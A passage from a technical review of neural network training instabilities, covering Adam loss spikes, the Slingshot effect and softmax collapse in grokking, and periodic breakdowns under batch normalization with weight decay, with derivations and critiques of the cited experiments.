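Mini-batch noise often pushed the curvature along the gradient above the threshold for a single step without causing a spike. The researchers therefore took the lowest of the values at the previous, current and next steps. This minimum exceeded the threshold at all seven spikes and nowhere else. Because it requires the next step's value, it can confirm that a spike is starting but cannot forecast one. Retraining with β₂ = 0.9 mitigated the spikes.

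They also trained a language model with 187 million weights on 100 billion tokens of text. Its loss spiked several times at β₂ = 0.999, although gradient clipping capped the size of each gradient. Spikes were less frequent when β₂ was 0.9 or 0.85. In the one spike they examined closely, gradients in some layers shrank beforehand and the curvature along the gradient exceeded the threshold.

Cohen and colleagues found that a lower β₂ led a wide residual network to sharper solutions with higher test error, though they do not claim that the sharpness caused the error. Not every spike is harmful. In small transformers trained by Bai and colleagues, test loss improved after some spikes and got worse after others, and the curvature along the gradient exceeded the threshold in both cases.

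### Sharper regions at lower loss

An alternative explanation puts the cause in the loss surface. Li, Xu and Zhang (2023), in *Loss Spike in Training Neural Networks*, propose that spikes occur where regions of lower loss are also sharper. Their example is

f(x, y) = (50x + 200)y² − x + 5, for x > −4

This is a valley with its floor at y = 0. Along the floor the loss is 5 − x, so it falls as x grows, while the curvature across the valley, 100x + 400, rises. Gradient descent moves towards larger x until that curvature exceeds 2/η, and then y starts to oscillate. The slope with respect to x is 50y² − 1, which becomes positive once |y| exceeds about 0.14, so gradient descent then moves back towards smaller x, where the valley is flatter.

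This is the same feedback as self-stabilization. The pull towards larger x is progressive sharpening, and the 50y² term is the restoring effect of the oscillation. Li and colleagues found matching behavior in small networks and in VGG-11, all trained with gradient descent. In the spikes they examined closely, the loss rose while the sharpness was above 2/η and fell once the sharpness was below that value.

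They acknowledge that this structure does not explain why the loss falls so quickly after the peak. They argue that it does so because the error at the peak consists mainly of smooth, slowly varying changes in the network's output, which networks tend to learn fastest. Measurements on a small network supported this.

The loss can spike when Adam minimizes the parabola, whose curvature is constant, and it can also spike when a network is trained by gradient descent, without Adam's running averages. Both mechanisms can therefore cause spikes, but neither experiment shows which one caused a particular spike in a network trained with Adam.

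The most direct evidence comes from the network with 1,000 hidden units. Its ordinary sharpness settled early, while its preconditioned sharpness kept rising as v decayed. The preconditioned sharpness therefore crossed the threshold because the divisors fell, not because the loss surface sharpened. Bai and colleagues also report Adam runs on small sets of images in which the ordinary sharpness never reached 2/η. This evidence is weaker because 2/η is not the limit on ordinary sharpness under Adam, so a sharpening loss surface could still have contributed to those spikes.

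Their experiment with ε does not distinguish between the two explanations either. Raising ε to 0.1 at step 184 removed the spike without changing the weights or the loss surface. But it also enlarged every divisor, which would restore stability whether v had fallen or the loss surface had sharpened. Lowering β₂ is a more specific test because it shortens the delay and leaves the threshold unchanged. Even so, a network retrained with a different β₂ follows a different path and may reach regions with different curvature.

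A better test would freeze the divisors shortly before a spike. The preconditioned sharpness should then stop rising if the divisors' decay is the cause, but still cross the threshold if the loss surface is sharpening. Cohen and colleagues did something similar in a run at a very small learning rate, where the preconditioned sharpness had settled below the threshold. When they froze v at step 6,000, the preconditioned sharpness quickly rose to the threshold. The loss surface in that run was sharpening, and growth in v had been holding the preconditioned sharpness down.

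### Vanishing gradients in early layers

*A Theory on Adam Instability in Large-Scale Machine Learning* (Molybog, Albert and colleagues, 2023) offers a third explanation, based on language models that Meta trained with 7 billion to 546 billion weights. The largest model had prominent spikes and the two smallest had none. Like Bai and colleagues' explanation, this one starts with gradients that become very small in some layers, but it gives ε a different role.

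In the 546-billion-weight model, the gradients of four layers fell below ε, which was 10⁻⁸. The divisors in those layers were then roughly equal to ε, so the updates were tiny. Because the weights hardly moved and the batches were very large, each weight's gradient stayed nearly the same from one step to the next. Eventually a batch produced gradients larger than ε. The divisors no longer suppressed the updates, and many weights in the layer moved at once by amounts close to η. This produced still larger gradients, in a process that Molybog and colleagues compare to a chain reaction. Once the gradients varied enough from step to step, training usually recovered.

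This would explain why engineers can sometimes avoid a spike by going back to a checkpoint and skipping some batches. The argument that such a coordinated update must raise the loss is less convincing, because it relies on the claim that a random vector in many dimensions is almost perpendicular to the vector of its signs. But for independent Gaussian entries, the cosine of the angle between them is about 0.8, so the two point in broadly similar directions.

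Full-batch experiments by Bai and colleagues show that small networks can spike without an unusual batch, but an unusual batch could still trigger spikes in large models. This remains possible at the β₂ = 0.95 that Molybog and colleagues used, since a lower β₂ shortens the delay in v without removing it. Molybog and colleagues attribute the spikes to Adam because all the large training runs they knew of used it or a variant, but they note that confirming this would require a comparable run with SGD.

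Their advice on β₂ contains a slip. They suggest lowering β₁ and β₂ to average over more steps, but lower values average over fewer. The advice itself agrees with Bai and colleagues, but the reasoning behind it implies that a longer average should help. The results from the 187-million-weight model are evidence against that reasoning, at least for β₂.

Changing ε would be a sharper test, because the two explanations imply opposite remedies. If decaying divisors cause the spikes, a larger ε should prevent them by setting a minimum for the divisors. If the spikes come from gradients that stay below ε and then suddenly exceed it, a smaller ε should help. Bai and colleagues report some success with a larger ε in a small network. Molybog and colleagues report some success in initial high-precision experiments, where they lowered ε or reset the optimizer when the updates became coordinated. Neither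 group tried both a larger and a smaller ε on the same large model.

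## Repeated loss spikes after the training data are fitted

A classifier trained with Adam and no weight decay (a small pull on every weight towards zero) can have repeated loss spikes in the terminal phase, after it has learned every training example. By then, the running averages of gradient size that Adam divides by are tiny, so a small disturbance can produce a large update. Some researchers attribute the disturbance to the curvature of the loss surface, others to rounding errors in calculating the loss of a very confident network.

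### The Slingshot effect and grokking

In *The Slingshot Mechanism*, Thilak, Littwin and colleagues (2022) trained a two-layer transformer with about 450,000 weights on modular division. Given two numbers a and b, the model had to find the number c for which b × c and a leave the same remainder when divided by 97. The researchers used Adam with η = 0.001, ε = 10⁻⁸, batches of 512 and no weight decay.

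The network fitted its training data by about step 300, but its accuracy on held-out questions began to improve only after 100,000 steps. This long delay between fitting the training data and learning to handle new examples is called grokking. Alethea Power and colleagues first reported it on tasks of the same kind.

During the long wait, the norm of the last layer's weights went through a cycle. It grew quickly while the training loss stayed low. Then the growth stopped abruptly, the loss spiked, and the network misclassified some training examples it had previously got right. The norm plateaued before growing again. Thilak and colleagues call one full cycle, from the start of the fast growth to the end of the plateau, a Slingshot effect. The features (the activations that enter the last layer) barely changed while the norm grew, then changed rapidly when the growth stopped.

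The same cycle appeared in vision transformers, convolutional networks, fully connected networks and even a six-layer linear network. It appeared with Adam, its variant AdamW and RMSProp, an older method that also divides by a running average of squared gradients. Thilak and colleagues did not see it with AdaGrad, whose divisors never shrink, or with SGD, even after training the transformer for three times as many steps.

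The cycle therefore seems to depend on Adam's shrinking divisors, but it may not require the delay in Adam's averages. It appeared on a small synthetic dataset even with β₁ = β₂ = 0, where each step uses only the current gradient. Adam then divides each gradient by its own size plus ε, which still amplifies small gradients.

### The curvature explanation

Thilak and colleagues suggest that the weights keep growing until the loss surface curves too sharply for the optimizer, which then flings them into another region. They illustrate this with a simplified Adam on a quadratic loss:

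x ← x − ηg/(|g| + ε)

Near the minimum, the gradient g vanishes and the divisor shrinks to ε. The update is then gradient descent with a learning rate of η/ε, which is stable only if the curvature is below 2ε/η. At η = 0.001 and ε = 10⁻⁸, this limit is 0.00002. Increasing ε to 10⁻⁵ raises the limit to 0.02. On this view, training with a small ε must reach an extremely flat region, or the updates will push the network out of the region it is in.

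Two experiments by Thilak and colleagues fit this explanation. In the first, they measured the curvature along each update u, which is uᵀHu/‖u‖², on four arithmetic tasks. The curvature peaked briefly whenever the last-layer norm stopped growing. In the second, they raised ε to 10⁻⁵ and the cycle disappeared, but the network also failed to generalize within 500,000 steps.

Neither experiment shows that curvature starts the spike. Something else could have moved the weights into a sharply curved region. A larger ε shrinks the steps taken on tiny gradients, regardless of why large steps are destabilizing. Thilak and colleagues acknowledged that they had no satisfactory theory, and in the journal version, *The Slingshot Effect* (2024), they still called for a revised theoretical analysis of the effect's origin.

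### Softmax collapse

A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant binary digits, so the next representable number after 1 is 1 + 2⁻²³. If a program adds a number much smaller than 2⁻²³ to 1, the result is still 1, which is called an absorption error.

To compute cross-entropy, software subtracts the largest logit from all the others and adds up the exponentials. When the largest logit belongs to the correct class, this sum is

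1 + Σ exp(−mₖ)

where mₖ is the margin by which the correct logit exceeds the logit of wrong class k. An exponential is smaller than 2⁻²³ once its margin exceeds 23 ln 2, or about 16. Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, take this as the point where the sum becomes exactly 1. (With the usual rounding to the nearest number, a single wrong class needs a slightly larger margin, 24 ln 2, or 16.6.) The computed probability p of the correct class is then exactly 1, so the loss is exactly zero. The gradient with respect to the correct logit, p − 1, is also exactly zero. Prieto and colleagues call this softmax collapse.

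The gradients for the wrong classes remain nonzero. Each equals that class's probability, and a 32-bit floating-point number can be far smaller than 2⁻²³ as long as it isn't added to 1. With two classes and a margin of 17, the true gradients are about −4 × 10⁻⁸ for the correct logit and 4 × 10⁻⁸ for the wrong one, but the computer gets zero for the correct logit and 4 × 10⁻⁸ for the wrong one.

Margins grow this large because larger logits keep lowering the loss. Prieto and colleagues found that soon after a network fitted its data, its updates turned towards the direction that simply scales up the weights, with a cosine that reached 0.9 in the output layers. On modular addition, softmax collapse came earlier with 32-bit arithmetic than with 64-bit, where collapse requires a margin above 52 ln 2, or about 36. The network stopped improving on new examples when collapse began. The researchers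 left open whether collapse also causes Slingshots.

### From a rounding error to a drift

Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking or Glitching?*, argue that it does. Their derivation starts from the last layer, where the logit of class k is Wₖ·h, the dot product of that class's weight vector and the feature vector h. Let q be the total probability given to the wrong classes. With exact arithmetic, the gradients with respect to the logits sum to zero, because the correct class contributes −q and the wrong classes together contribute q.

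The gradient for the weight vector Wₖ is the gradient for logit k times h. If the logit gradients add up to zero, a step of gradient descent therefore leaves the mean weight vector W̄, averaged over all K classes, where it was. After softmax collapse the correct class contributes nothing, the sum is q, and the mean starts to move. Averaged over a batch with equal numbers from each class, the change is

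W̄ → W̄ − (ηq/K) h̄

where h̄ is the mean feature vector. The features also change, because the gradient flows back through the last layer. Its component along W̄ is qW̄, so

h̄ → h̄ − ηq W̄

Each update pushes one of the means, h̄ or W̄, in the direction opposite to the other. If h̄ = −√K W̄, both updates multiply their vectors by the same factor, 1 + ηq/√K. The two vectors approach this relation from almost any starting point, so they come to point in opposite directions and grow exponentially. Liu and colleagues call this process numerical feature inflation.

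The derivation assumes that all examples of a class have nearly the same features, that q changes slowly, and that features move as freely as weights. Rounding error determines the direction of the drift, but under plain gradient descent, which the derivation also assumes, the drift would be far too slow at ordinary learning rates. With η = 0.001, q = 10⁻⁷ and ten classes, growth by a factor of e would take about 30 billion steps. Adam is needed to make the drift fast. If its divisors have fallen to ε = 10⁻⁸, the effective learning rate is 100,000 and the same growth takes about 300 steps.

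### When the gradient returns

Growth in W̄ does not itself change any prediction, because adding the same vector to every class's weights adds the same amount to every logit. According to Liu and colleagues, the instability arises because each example's features move along the shared direction at a rate proportional to that example's own q, so the least confident examples move fastest. The examples in a class spread out until some margins fall back below about 16. For those examples, the correct class's gradient jumps from zero to about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷.

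Liu and colleagues estimate Adam's response for η = 0.001, β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.95. They measured an average gradient of about 3 × 10⁻⁹ before the spike, which gives

m = 0.9 × (3 × 10⁻⁹) + 0.1 × (1.19 × 10⁻⁷) ≈ 1.5 × 10⁻⁸

√v = √(0.95 × (3 × 10⁻⁹)² + 0.05 × (1.19 × 10⁻⁷)²) ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻⁸

With ε = 10⁻⁸, the update is 0.001 × 1.5/(2.7 + 1), or about 0.0004. This calculation adds ε after taking the square root, as Adam does. The paper's formula puts ε inside the root, which would make the update thousands of times smaller.

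In the last layer of a trained network, the average update was about 0.00001 before a spike. At the spike, the updates clustered around 0.0004 and −0.0004. Because so many weights moved this far at once, the predictions became almost random.

The agreement is good but not specific to rounding, because with these settings any gradient that is suddenly much larger than the earlier ones produces a first step of about 0.45η. The calculation also does not explain the 40-fold jump, because a steady gradient of 3 × 10⁻⁹ would already produce updates of about 0.00023, far above the measured average.

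The theory also does not explain the plateau. After a spike, the weight norms stay roughly constant while the mean feature and the logits shrink back to their earlier size. Liu and colleagues hypothesize that the layers had been aligned in a way that amplified the features, and that the large update disrupts this alignment.

### Tests of the rounding explanation

Liu and colleagues changed the arithmetic, the network or the optimizer and checked whether the late spikes remained.

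| Change | Late spikes |
|---|---|
| Compute only the loss in 64 bits | gone |
| Subtract the mean from each example's logit gradients | gone |
| Batch normalization directly before the last layer | gone |
| Batch normalization only among the convolutional layers | remain |
| Layer normalization directly before the last layer | remain, and start sooner |
| Keep all logits within 100 of the largest | remain |
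| Raise Adam's ε to 10⁻⁶ | fewer |
| Raise Adam's ε to 10⁻⁵ | gone |

The 64-bit test is the strongest evidence. Calculating the loss in 64 bits removes the spikes, even though the weights stay in 32 bits and the architecture, data and optimizer settings are the same. The exact loss surface alone does not explain this, because the extra digits do not alter that surface.

Subtracting the mean makes the gradients sum to zero again without extra precision, but it also makes the correct class's gradient nonzero again. If all the wrong classes are equally likely, the result is exactly the true gradient divided by K. The test therefore confirms that the rounding error matters, but it does not show whether the drift or the missing gradient is responsible.

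Batch normalization separates the two explanations better. When placed directly before the last layer, it subtracts the mean feature h̄, which breaks the feedback between h̄ and W̄, but it does not correct the rounding. The network with this change settled at a loss of exactly zero, in softmax collapse, without spiking, which supports the drift explanation. Thilak and colleagues had seen Slingshots in a network with batch normalization, but that network applied it earlier and followed it with ReLU activations, which can bring back a nonzero mean. Layer normalization rescales each example separately, so it does not remove a direction that all the examples share.

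The limit of 100 on the logits prevented underflow, a different numerical error in which a 32-bit exponential itself rounds to zero. Underflow occurs only when a logit trails the largest by at least about 103. Spikes continued with the limit in place, so absorption is enough to cause them.

Liu and colleagues also trained a narrow network, with 20 units per hidden layer. In 32-bit precision, its loss spiked both early and late in training. In 64-bit precision, the late spikes disappeared, but the early ones, which occurred while the top Hessian eigenvalue was still large, remained. The early spikes are therefore edge-of-stability oscillations, which do not depend on rounding, and the late ones are Slingshots. The loss curve from a single 32-bit run would not be enough to show that the two groups of spikes have different causes.

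Changing ε does not show which explanation is right, because a larger ε raises the curvature limit of 2ε/η, as Thilak and colleagues predicted, but also slows the drift and shrinks the update when the gradient returns. Liu and colleagues switched from Adam to plain gradient descent with η = 100,000 as soon as the loss reached exactly zero. A spike came at about the same epoch as with Adam, and training then diverged permanently. So Adam's running averages help a run recover but are not needed to start a spike. This experiment does not separate the explanations either, because at η = 100,000 the curvature limit 2/η is only 0.00002, so curvature could equally have caused the instability.

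### Near-zero curvature and the curvature peak

Liu and colleagues prove that under cross-entropy the top Hessian eigenvalue tends to zero as the predicted probabilities approach the labels, provided the network's first and second derivatives stay bounded. They conclude that curvature does not cause Slingshots. This seems to conflict with the curvature peaks that Thilak and colleagues measured.

Both results can hold because they describe different moments. The quantity uᵀHu/‖u‖² cannot exceed the top eigenvalue, so the top eigenvalue must be large when the measured curvature peaks. With two classes, the curvature scales with p(1 − p), which is about 10⁻⁷ at a margin of 16 and 0.25 at a margin of zero, roughly two million times larger. An update that reduces the margins to zero therefore makes the curvature large again almost immediately. The top eigenvalue can be close to zero until the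 spike begins and then jump as a result of the spike.

But a small eigenvalue does not prove that Adam was stable beforehand. Liu and colleagues compare the vanishing eigenvalue with 2/η, which is 2,000 at η = 0.001, but Adam's threshold is 38/η, or 38,000, and it applies to the preconditioned Hessian. If Adam's divisors are all close to 10⁻⁸, a Hessian eigenvalue of 0.0005 becomes 50,000 after preconditioning, which is above the threshold for instability. Under cross-entropy, the gradients shrink along with the curvature, so dividing by √v can offset much of the flattening until the gradients are small compared with ε.

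The vanishing Hessian is therefore weaker evidence against the curvature explanation than the 64-bit test is. Rounding could also start a Slingshot by changing the gradients and divisors until Adam crosses its own stability threshold. Researchers could test this directly by tracking the preconditioned Hessian over the last steps before a spike, in both 32-bit and 64-bit precision.

### Similar spikes without softmax

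Independent experiments support a role for rounding, but a limited one. In *Delayed Robustness Is Not Grokking*, van den Beemt, van Laarhoven and Loog (2026) trained a four-layer fully connected network on 1,000 images of handwritten digits, continuing long after it had fitted them. With cross-entropy and 32-bit arithmetic, the loss became unstable when a large share of the examples were in softmax collapse, but with 64-bit arithmetic it stayed stable for all one million steps.

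They also trained the network with squared error, which involves no softmax. Adam's loss again became very unstable late in training, and this time accuracy fell. Many units died, outputting zero for every training image. Raising ε to 10⁻⁴ removed the instability, as did switching to AMSGrad, a variant of Adam that divides by the square root of the largest v so far, which keeps the divisors from shrinking.

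Softmax rounding cannot explain the squared-error spikes. They are consistent with the decay of v that Bai and colleagues demonstrated on a parabola. Van den Beemt and colleagues compare them to Slingshots because the loss curves have similar shapes. But a Slingshot also requires the last layer's weights to repeatedly grow and plateau, which a similar loss curve does not establish.

Hinge loss is another possible exception. It is exactly zero once an example's margin passes a fixed value, so its gradient can vanish without rounding. The forum post *the slingshot helps with learning* offers an explanation of Slingshots in small networks trained with hinge loss to compute the parity of a few input bits, and reports that the explanation partly carries over to cross-entropy. The more general cause may therefore be a gradient that vanishes and returns, and softmax collapse is one way to produce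 this.

The effect of the learning rate is also unsettled. Liu and colleagues found that smaller learning rates made Slingshots more likely, while van den Beemt and colleagues found that larger ones made the instability start earlier and become more extreme. Neither the drift equations nor the curvature limit explains Liu and colleagues' result, because at a smaller η the equations predict slower growth and the limit, 2ε/η, rises. Liu and colleagues suggest that small steps lead to sharper minima, which is hard to reconcile with their argument that curvature plays no part.

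### Why many runs have no Slingshots

On CIFAR-10, Liu and colleagues trained a fully connected network, a VGG-11 with and without batch normalization, and a vision transformer, each from five random starts. All 20 runs had Slingshots, but ResNet18, an 18-layer residual network, had none.

The researchers attribute the exception to how quickly ResNet18 becomes confident. Exponential growth requires the wrong-class probability q to stay roughly constant. It nearly did in the other networks before a spike, but in ResNet18 it kept falling quickly. If q falls in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of steps, the accumulated growth is only polynomial. This explanation fits the theory, but the researchers offered it after seeing the result, and they did not slow the fall of q in ResNet18 to see whether spikes would appear.

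Van den Beemt and colleagues trained a different ResNet18, one without batch normalization, and its logits grew so fast that 64-bit arithmetic only delayed softmax collapse. Because rounding error can still affect a network in 64-bit arithmetic, the 64-bit test is informative only if the researcher also counts collapsed examples.

Mini-batches make Slingshots less likely because the examples rarely all collapse at the same time. When Liu and colleagues trained VGG-11 with batches of 256, about half the examples had collapsed after a million steps. The other half still produced gradients for their correct classes, which kept Adam's averages from becoming too small, and the loss did not spike. But the mean feature and the logits grew rapidly. Subtracting W̄ or applying batch normalization before the last layer slowed this growth considerably, so the drift can affect a run whose loss curve looks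 normal.

Mini-batches do not always prevent the spikes. Thilak and colleagues saw Slingshots with batches of 512 on modular division, and in a vision transformer trained on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images. Dataset size does not seem to matter much. With full-batch Adam, Liu and colleagues saw Slingshots on datasets of 200 to 50,000 images.

Label smoothing, which sets the target probability of the correct class slightly below 1, prevents collapse by giving the logits a finite optimum. With ten classes and a target of 0.9, the best margin is ln 81, or about 4.4, far below 16. Liu and colleagues found that label smoothing removed the Slingshots but that other spikes appeared instead, which they attribute to the edge of stability. With label smoothing, the predictions no longer approach certainty, so the curvature does not vanish.

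### The opposite result in a language model

Liu and colleagues also trained a language model with 110 million weights on web text, without weight decay. Each step used about 131,000 tokens (words or parts of words), and roughly 4,000 of them had a loss of exactly zero, often in fixed phrases such as form fields asking for a first and last name. Softmax collapse therefore occurs in language models, even though most of the text is never fully predictable.

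The logits grew more with a 64-bit loss, which reduces rounding error, than with a 32-bit loss. After 100,000 steps, the mean logit was 498 with the 64-bit loss and 183 with the 32-bit loss. This suggests that rounding was not the main reason for the growth.

Liu and colleagues attribute this to uneven word frequencies. The derivation of the drift assumed equal numbers of examples in each class, but a few tokens make up much of any text. Training on such text can produce a large mean weight vector W̄ even with exact arithmetic, and the features then grow in the same direction as W̄. The rounding error pushes the two in opposite directions, so it would partly hold back this growth. Removing W̄ from the last layer stabilized the logits, as expected from this explanation. This confirms that the mean matters but does not test whether rounding opposes the effect of word frequencies. A more direct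 test would compare 32-bit and 64-bit losses on data with equally frequent tokens.

### Grokking without Slingshots

Thilak and colleagues found that, in runs without weight decay or other regularization, grokking occurred almost exclusively at the onset of Slingshots. With weight decay, grokking can occur without them. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained one-layer transformers to add numbers modulo 113 on 30 per cent of the possible pairs, using AdamW with weight decay. Their main network had memorized the training pairs by about epoch 1,400, but its loss on the other pairs dropped suddenly only after epoch 9,400. Many of their one-layer networks grokked without any Slingshots.

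Nanda and colleagues traced the delay to a gradual change inside the network. While the training and test losses hardly moved, the network was building a method of addition based on sines and cosines. The test loss fell when weight decay removed what remained of the memorized answers. Their two-layer networks did have Slingshots, and they could produce them in a one-layer network by lowering the precision of the loss calculation. This experiment came before the 64-bit tests and lowered precision where those tests raised it, so it is useful support for the role of rounding.

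Grokking does not require weight decay either. Prieto and colleagues prevented softmax collapse by replacing the exponential in softmax with a function that grows only linearly for positive logits and approaches zero slowly for negative ones. Networks then grokked without regularization while their weight norms rose. The researchers argue that softmax collapse normally stops unregularized networks from learning before they generalize.

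Slingshots may still help when nothing else prevents collapse. In a modular-division run by Liu and colleagues, test accuracy jumped with each spike and reached 100 per cent after 500,000 steps. Prieto and colleagues suggest that a spike can move the network out of full collapse, restoring the missing gradients so that learning resumes. The benefit is less consistent on images. Thilak and colleagues' vision transformers usually reached their best test accuracy after Slingshots had begun, but with some settings they reached it before the first Slingshot.

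The experiments with a larger ε cannot show that the spikes caused the generalization. Thilak and colleagues found that networks with ε = 10⁻⁵ neither spiked nor grokked on modular division. But Prieto and colleagues found that too large an ε can stop grokking even before softmax collapse, because with such an ε the tiny gradients left at that stage hardly move the weights.

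## Periodic breakdowns under normalization and weight decay

The Slingshot cycle can occur without normalization or weight decay. Networks that have both, as most large ones do, can go through a different cycle, in which weight decay shrinks the weights until training breaks down, and the breakdown makes them grow again. As the weights shrink, the sharpness can rise to the stability threshold even if the function the network computes doesn't change.

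### Scale-invariant weights

Batch normalization subtracts the batch mean from each unit's values and divides by their standard deviation. Multiplying the unit's incoming weights by a positive number c multiplies the values, the mean and the standard deviation by c, so the output doesn't change. For a layer with weights w,

L(cw) = L(w)

Differentiating both sides with respect to w gives c∇L(cw) = ∇L(w). Differentiating again gives c²H(cw) = H(w), where H is the Hessian. Therefore

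∇L(cw) = ∇L(w)/c and H(cw) = H(w)/c²

Halving the norm of scale-invariant weights leaves the network's function unchanged but doubles the gradient and quadruples the sharpness. In most networks a few weights, such as those of the last layer, are not scale-invariant. Li, Zhou and Xu (2026) show in *Weight-norm Criticality* that the sharpness of the whole network is still at least the top eigenvalue of the Hessian block for the scale-invariant weights. This eigenvalue grows as 1/c², where c is the norm of those weights.

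Differentiating L(cw) = L(w) with respect to c, at c = 1, gives w·∇L(w) = 0, so the gradient is always perpendicular to the weights. SGD with weight decay λ makes the update

w ← (1 − ηλ)w − η∇L(w)

and by Pythagoras' theorem the squared norm changes as follows:

‖w‖² → (1 − ηλ)²‖w‖² + η²‖∇L(w)‖²

Weight decay always reduces the weight norm, while the gradient always increases it. If the gradient is negligible, the norm halves in ln 2/(ηλ) steps. At η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, this is about 14,000 steps, or 35 epochs on CIFAR-10 with a batch size of 128.

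Only the direction of w affects the output, and a gradient step turns it by an angle of about η‖∇L(w)‖/‖w‖. Because the gradient scales as 1/‖w‖, this angle equals η/‖w‖² times the gradient norm at w/‖w‖. η/‖w‖² is called the effective learning rate, and it quadruples when the norm halves. By shrinking the norm, weight decay therefore acts like a rising learning rate. In *An Exponential Learning Rate Schedule for Deep Learning*, Li and Arora (2019) prove that SGD with weight decay produces the same sequence of functions as SGD without it but with a learning rate that grows by a factor of (1 − ηλ)⁻² per step. With momentum, the growth is faster. They successfully trained a residual network while raising the learning rate by 48 per cent every epoch.

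### A breakdown with two weights

*Reconciling Modern Deep Learning with Traditional Optimization Analyses* (Li, Lyu and Arora, 2020) illustrates the instability with the loss x²/(x² + y²), which depends only on the ratio of the two weights and is zero wherever x = 0. At these minima, the curvature in the x direction is 2/y², so gradient descent becomes unstable when y² falls below about η, the learning rate.

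With their settings, η = 0.1 and λ = 0.5, and a starting point of x = 0.01 and y = 1, weight decay shrinks y by 5 per cent per step. The valley becomes unstable at step 22, when y is about 0.32. By then x is so close to zero that the loss takes another 18 steps to reach 0.001. Two steps later the loss is 0.66. Those two steps also lengthen the weight vector from 0.13 to 0.53, which lowers the effective learning rate about 17-fold and makes the valley stable again. The loss falls to 0.07 by step 44, and weight decay starts to shorten the weight vector again.

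### The cycle in neural networks

Lobacheva, Kodryan and colleagues (2021), in *On the Periodic Behavior of Neural Network Training with Batch Normalization*, found the same cycle in a three-layer convolutional network and a ResNet-18, trained on CIFAR-10 and on its 100-class counterpart, CIFAR-100. To isolate the cause, they first made every trainable weight scale-invariant by adding normalization layers and freezing the last layer. They used plain SGD with a constant learning rate and λ = 0.001, and trained for 1,000 epochs. They divide each period into three phases:

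- **Phase A:** The loss is high and large gradients outweigh weight decay, so the norm grows and the effective learning rate falls.
- **Phase B:** The training error is near zero and the gradients are small, so weight decay shrinks the norm and the effective learning rate rises.
- **Phase C:** The steps become too large and the weights leave the low-loss region. The loss rises first, then the gradients lengthen the weights until the steps are small enough for training to recover.

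The best evidence for this mechanism comes from holding the norm fixed. One run at η = 0.01 broke down at epoch 200. Lobacheva and colleagues repeated it but fixed the norm from epoch 150 by rescaling the weights after every step, and the breakdown did not happen. When they fixed the norm from epoch 180 instead, training was already unstable, so the loss rose once, but it did not rise again. Kodryan, Lobacheva and colleagues later studied training at a fixed effective learning rate in *Training Scale-Invariant Neural Networks on the Sphere Can Happen in Three Regimes* (2022). Depending on that rate, the network converged, fluctuated chaotically around a steady level or diverged.

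The convolutional network had periodic breakdowns on CIFAR-10 at learning rates from about 0.003 to 0.3. At η = 1 the loss stayed high, so phase B never began. At η = 0.001 the norm shrank too slowly to cause a breakdown within 1,000 epochs. Higher learning rates gave shorter periods, and so did stronger weight decay, as expected if the time scale is 1/(ηλ).

Full-batch gradient descent also produced the cycle, with a longer phase B, so mini-batch noise is not necessary. The cycle also appeared with Adam, with layer normalization and when the last layer was trainable. Momentum made it faster. Randomly shifting and flipping the training images (data augmentation) delayed it because the network took longer to fit the more varied images. If the network was too small to fit them, phase A lasted for the whole run. Near-zero training loss is therefore the condition that ordinary training is most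 likely to fail to meet. Short runs and falling learning rates also keep the cycle from appearing.

After a breakdown, the network reaches a different solution from the one it had before. On CIFAR-10, averaging the predictions of networks from well-separated periods reduced test error about as much as averaging two independently trained networks. On CIFAR-100, the solutions remained more alike. Test error also fell after each of the early breakdowns, to a lower level than in the runs with a fixed norm.

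### Equilibrium or instability

Before this work, researchers held two views of what normalization and weight decay do together. On one view, the growth and shrinkage of the norm come into balance. Let G be the gradient norm after rescaling the weights to length one, so that ‖∇L(w)‖ = G/‖w‖. If G is steady and ηλ is small, the norm stops changing when

‖w‖² = G√(η/(2λ))

The effective learning rate is then √(2ηλ)/G, and each step rotates the weights by √(2ηλ) radians regardless of the gradient's size. At η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, the rotation is 0.01 radians per step.

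Li, Lyu and Arora argue that the network reaches this equilibrium in a number of steps proportional to 1/(ηλ), and that its behavior there depends only on the product ηλ. They trained a small network on handwritten digits with three schedules that had the same ηλ from epoch 81 onwards. The three then had almost the same training and test errors, averaged over 500 runs.

The other view is that training must become unstable. Li and Arora analyzed a simple example in which SGD reaches zero error with either normalization or weight decay but fails to converge with both. Once the gradients vanish, nothing stops the weight norm from shrinking. Even the 2020 paper in favor of equilibrium describes a residual network, trained on 1,000 images with full-batch gradient descent, that easily reached 100 per cent training accuracy but could not maintain it.

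Lobacheva and colleagues reconcile the two views by dropping the assumption that G is steady. If G varies between a lower bound ℓ and an upper bound M, then ‖w‖² eventually stays between ℓ√(η/(2λ)) and M√(η/(2λ)), provided the bounds are not too far apart. The norm can keep cycling within this range. They suspect that earlier experiments seemed to reach a fixed equilibrium because data augmentation and learning-rate schedules kept them in phase A. Their results with augmentation make this plausible, though they did not rerun the earlier experiments.

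*When Does Scale-Invariant Optimization Become Unstable?* (Amin, Chang and Khanna, 2026) shows that even an exact balance can be unstable. In a normalized linear regression problem that the paper solves completely, full-batch gradient descent with a constant learning rate and weight decay spirals away from the balance point. The spiral is slow because each step multiplies a small deviation by only about 1 + ηλ/2. At η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, the deviation takes about 40,000 steps to grow by a factor of e.

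### A known cause of rising sharpness

In normalized networks, weight decay is enough to explain why sharpness rises to the threshold, because shrinking the weight norm raises the sharpness even if the direction of the weights is fixed. Lyu, Li and Arora (2022) prove in *Understanding the Generalization Benefit of Normalization Layers* that full-batch gradient descent with small ηλ must reach the edge of stability this way once it is close to a suitable minimum. For most other networks, the rise in sharpness does not yet have a theoretical explanation.

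The weights then oscillate along the top eigenvector, and the oscillation and the effective learning rate rise and fall in turn. Meanwhile, the direction of the weights drifts towards lower spherical sharpness, which is the sharpness after rescaling the weights to length one. Ordinary sharpness can therefore stay near 2/η while the function moves to flatter regions. The proof assumes a smooth loss with a unique top eigenvalue.

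In one experiment, a VGG-11 fitted its CIFAR-10 training images by about step 680. Its test accuracy rose from 69.1 to 72.0 per cent over the next 47,000 steps as spherical sharpness fell. Training then became unstable, and test accuracy rose further, to 84.3 per cent. Removing either normalization or weight decay eliminated the effect.

Li, Zhou and Xu express the stability threshold as a critical norm for each scale-invariant layer. With S as the curvature of the layer's block of the Hessian, the layer becomes unstable when

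‖w‖ < √(η‖w‖²S/2)

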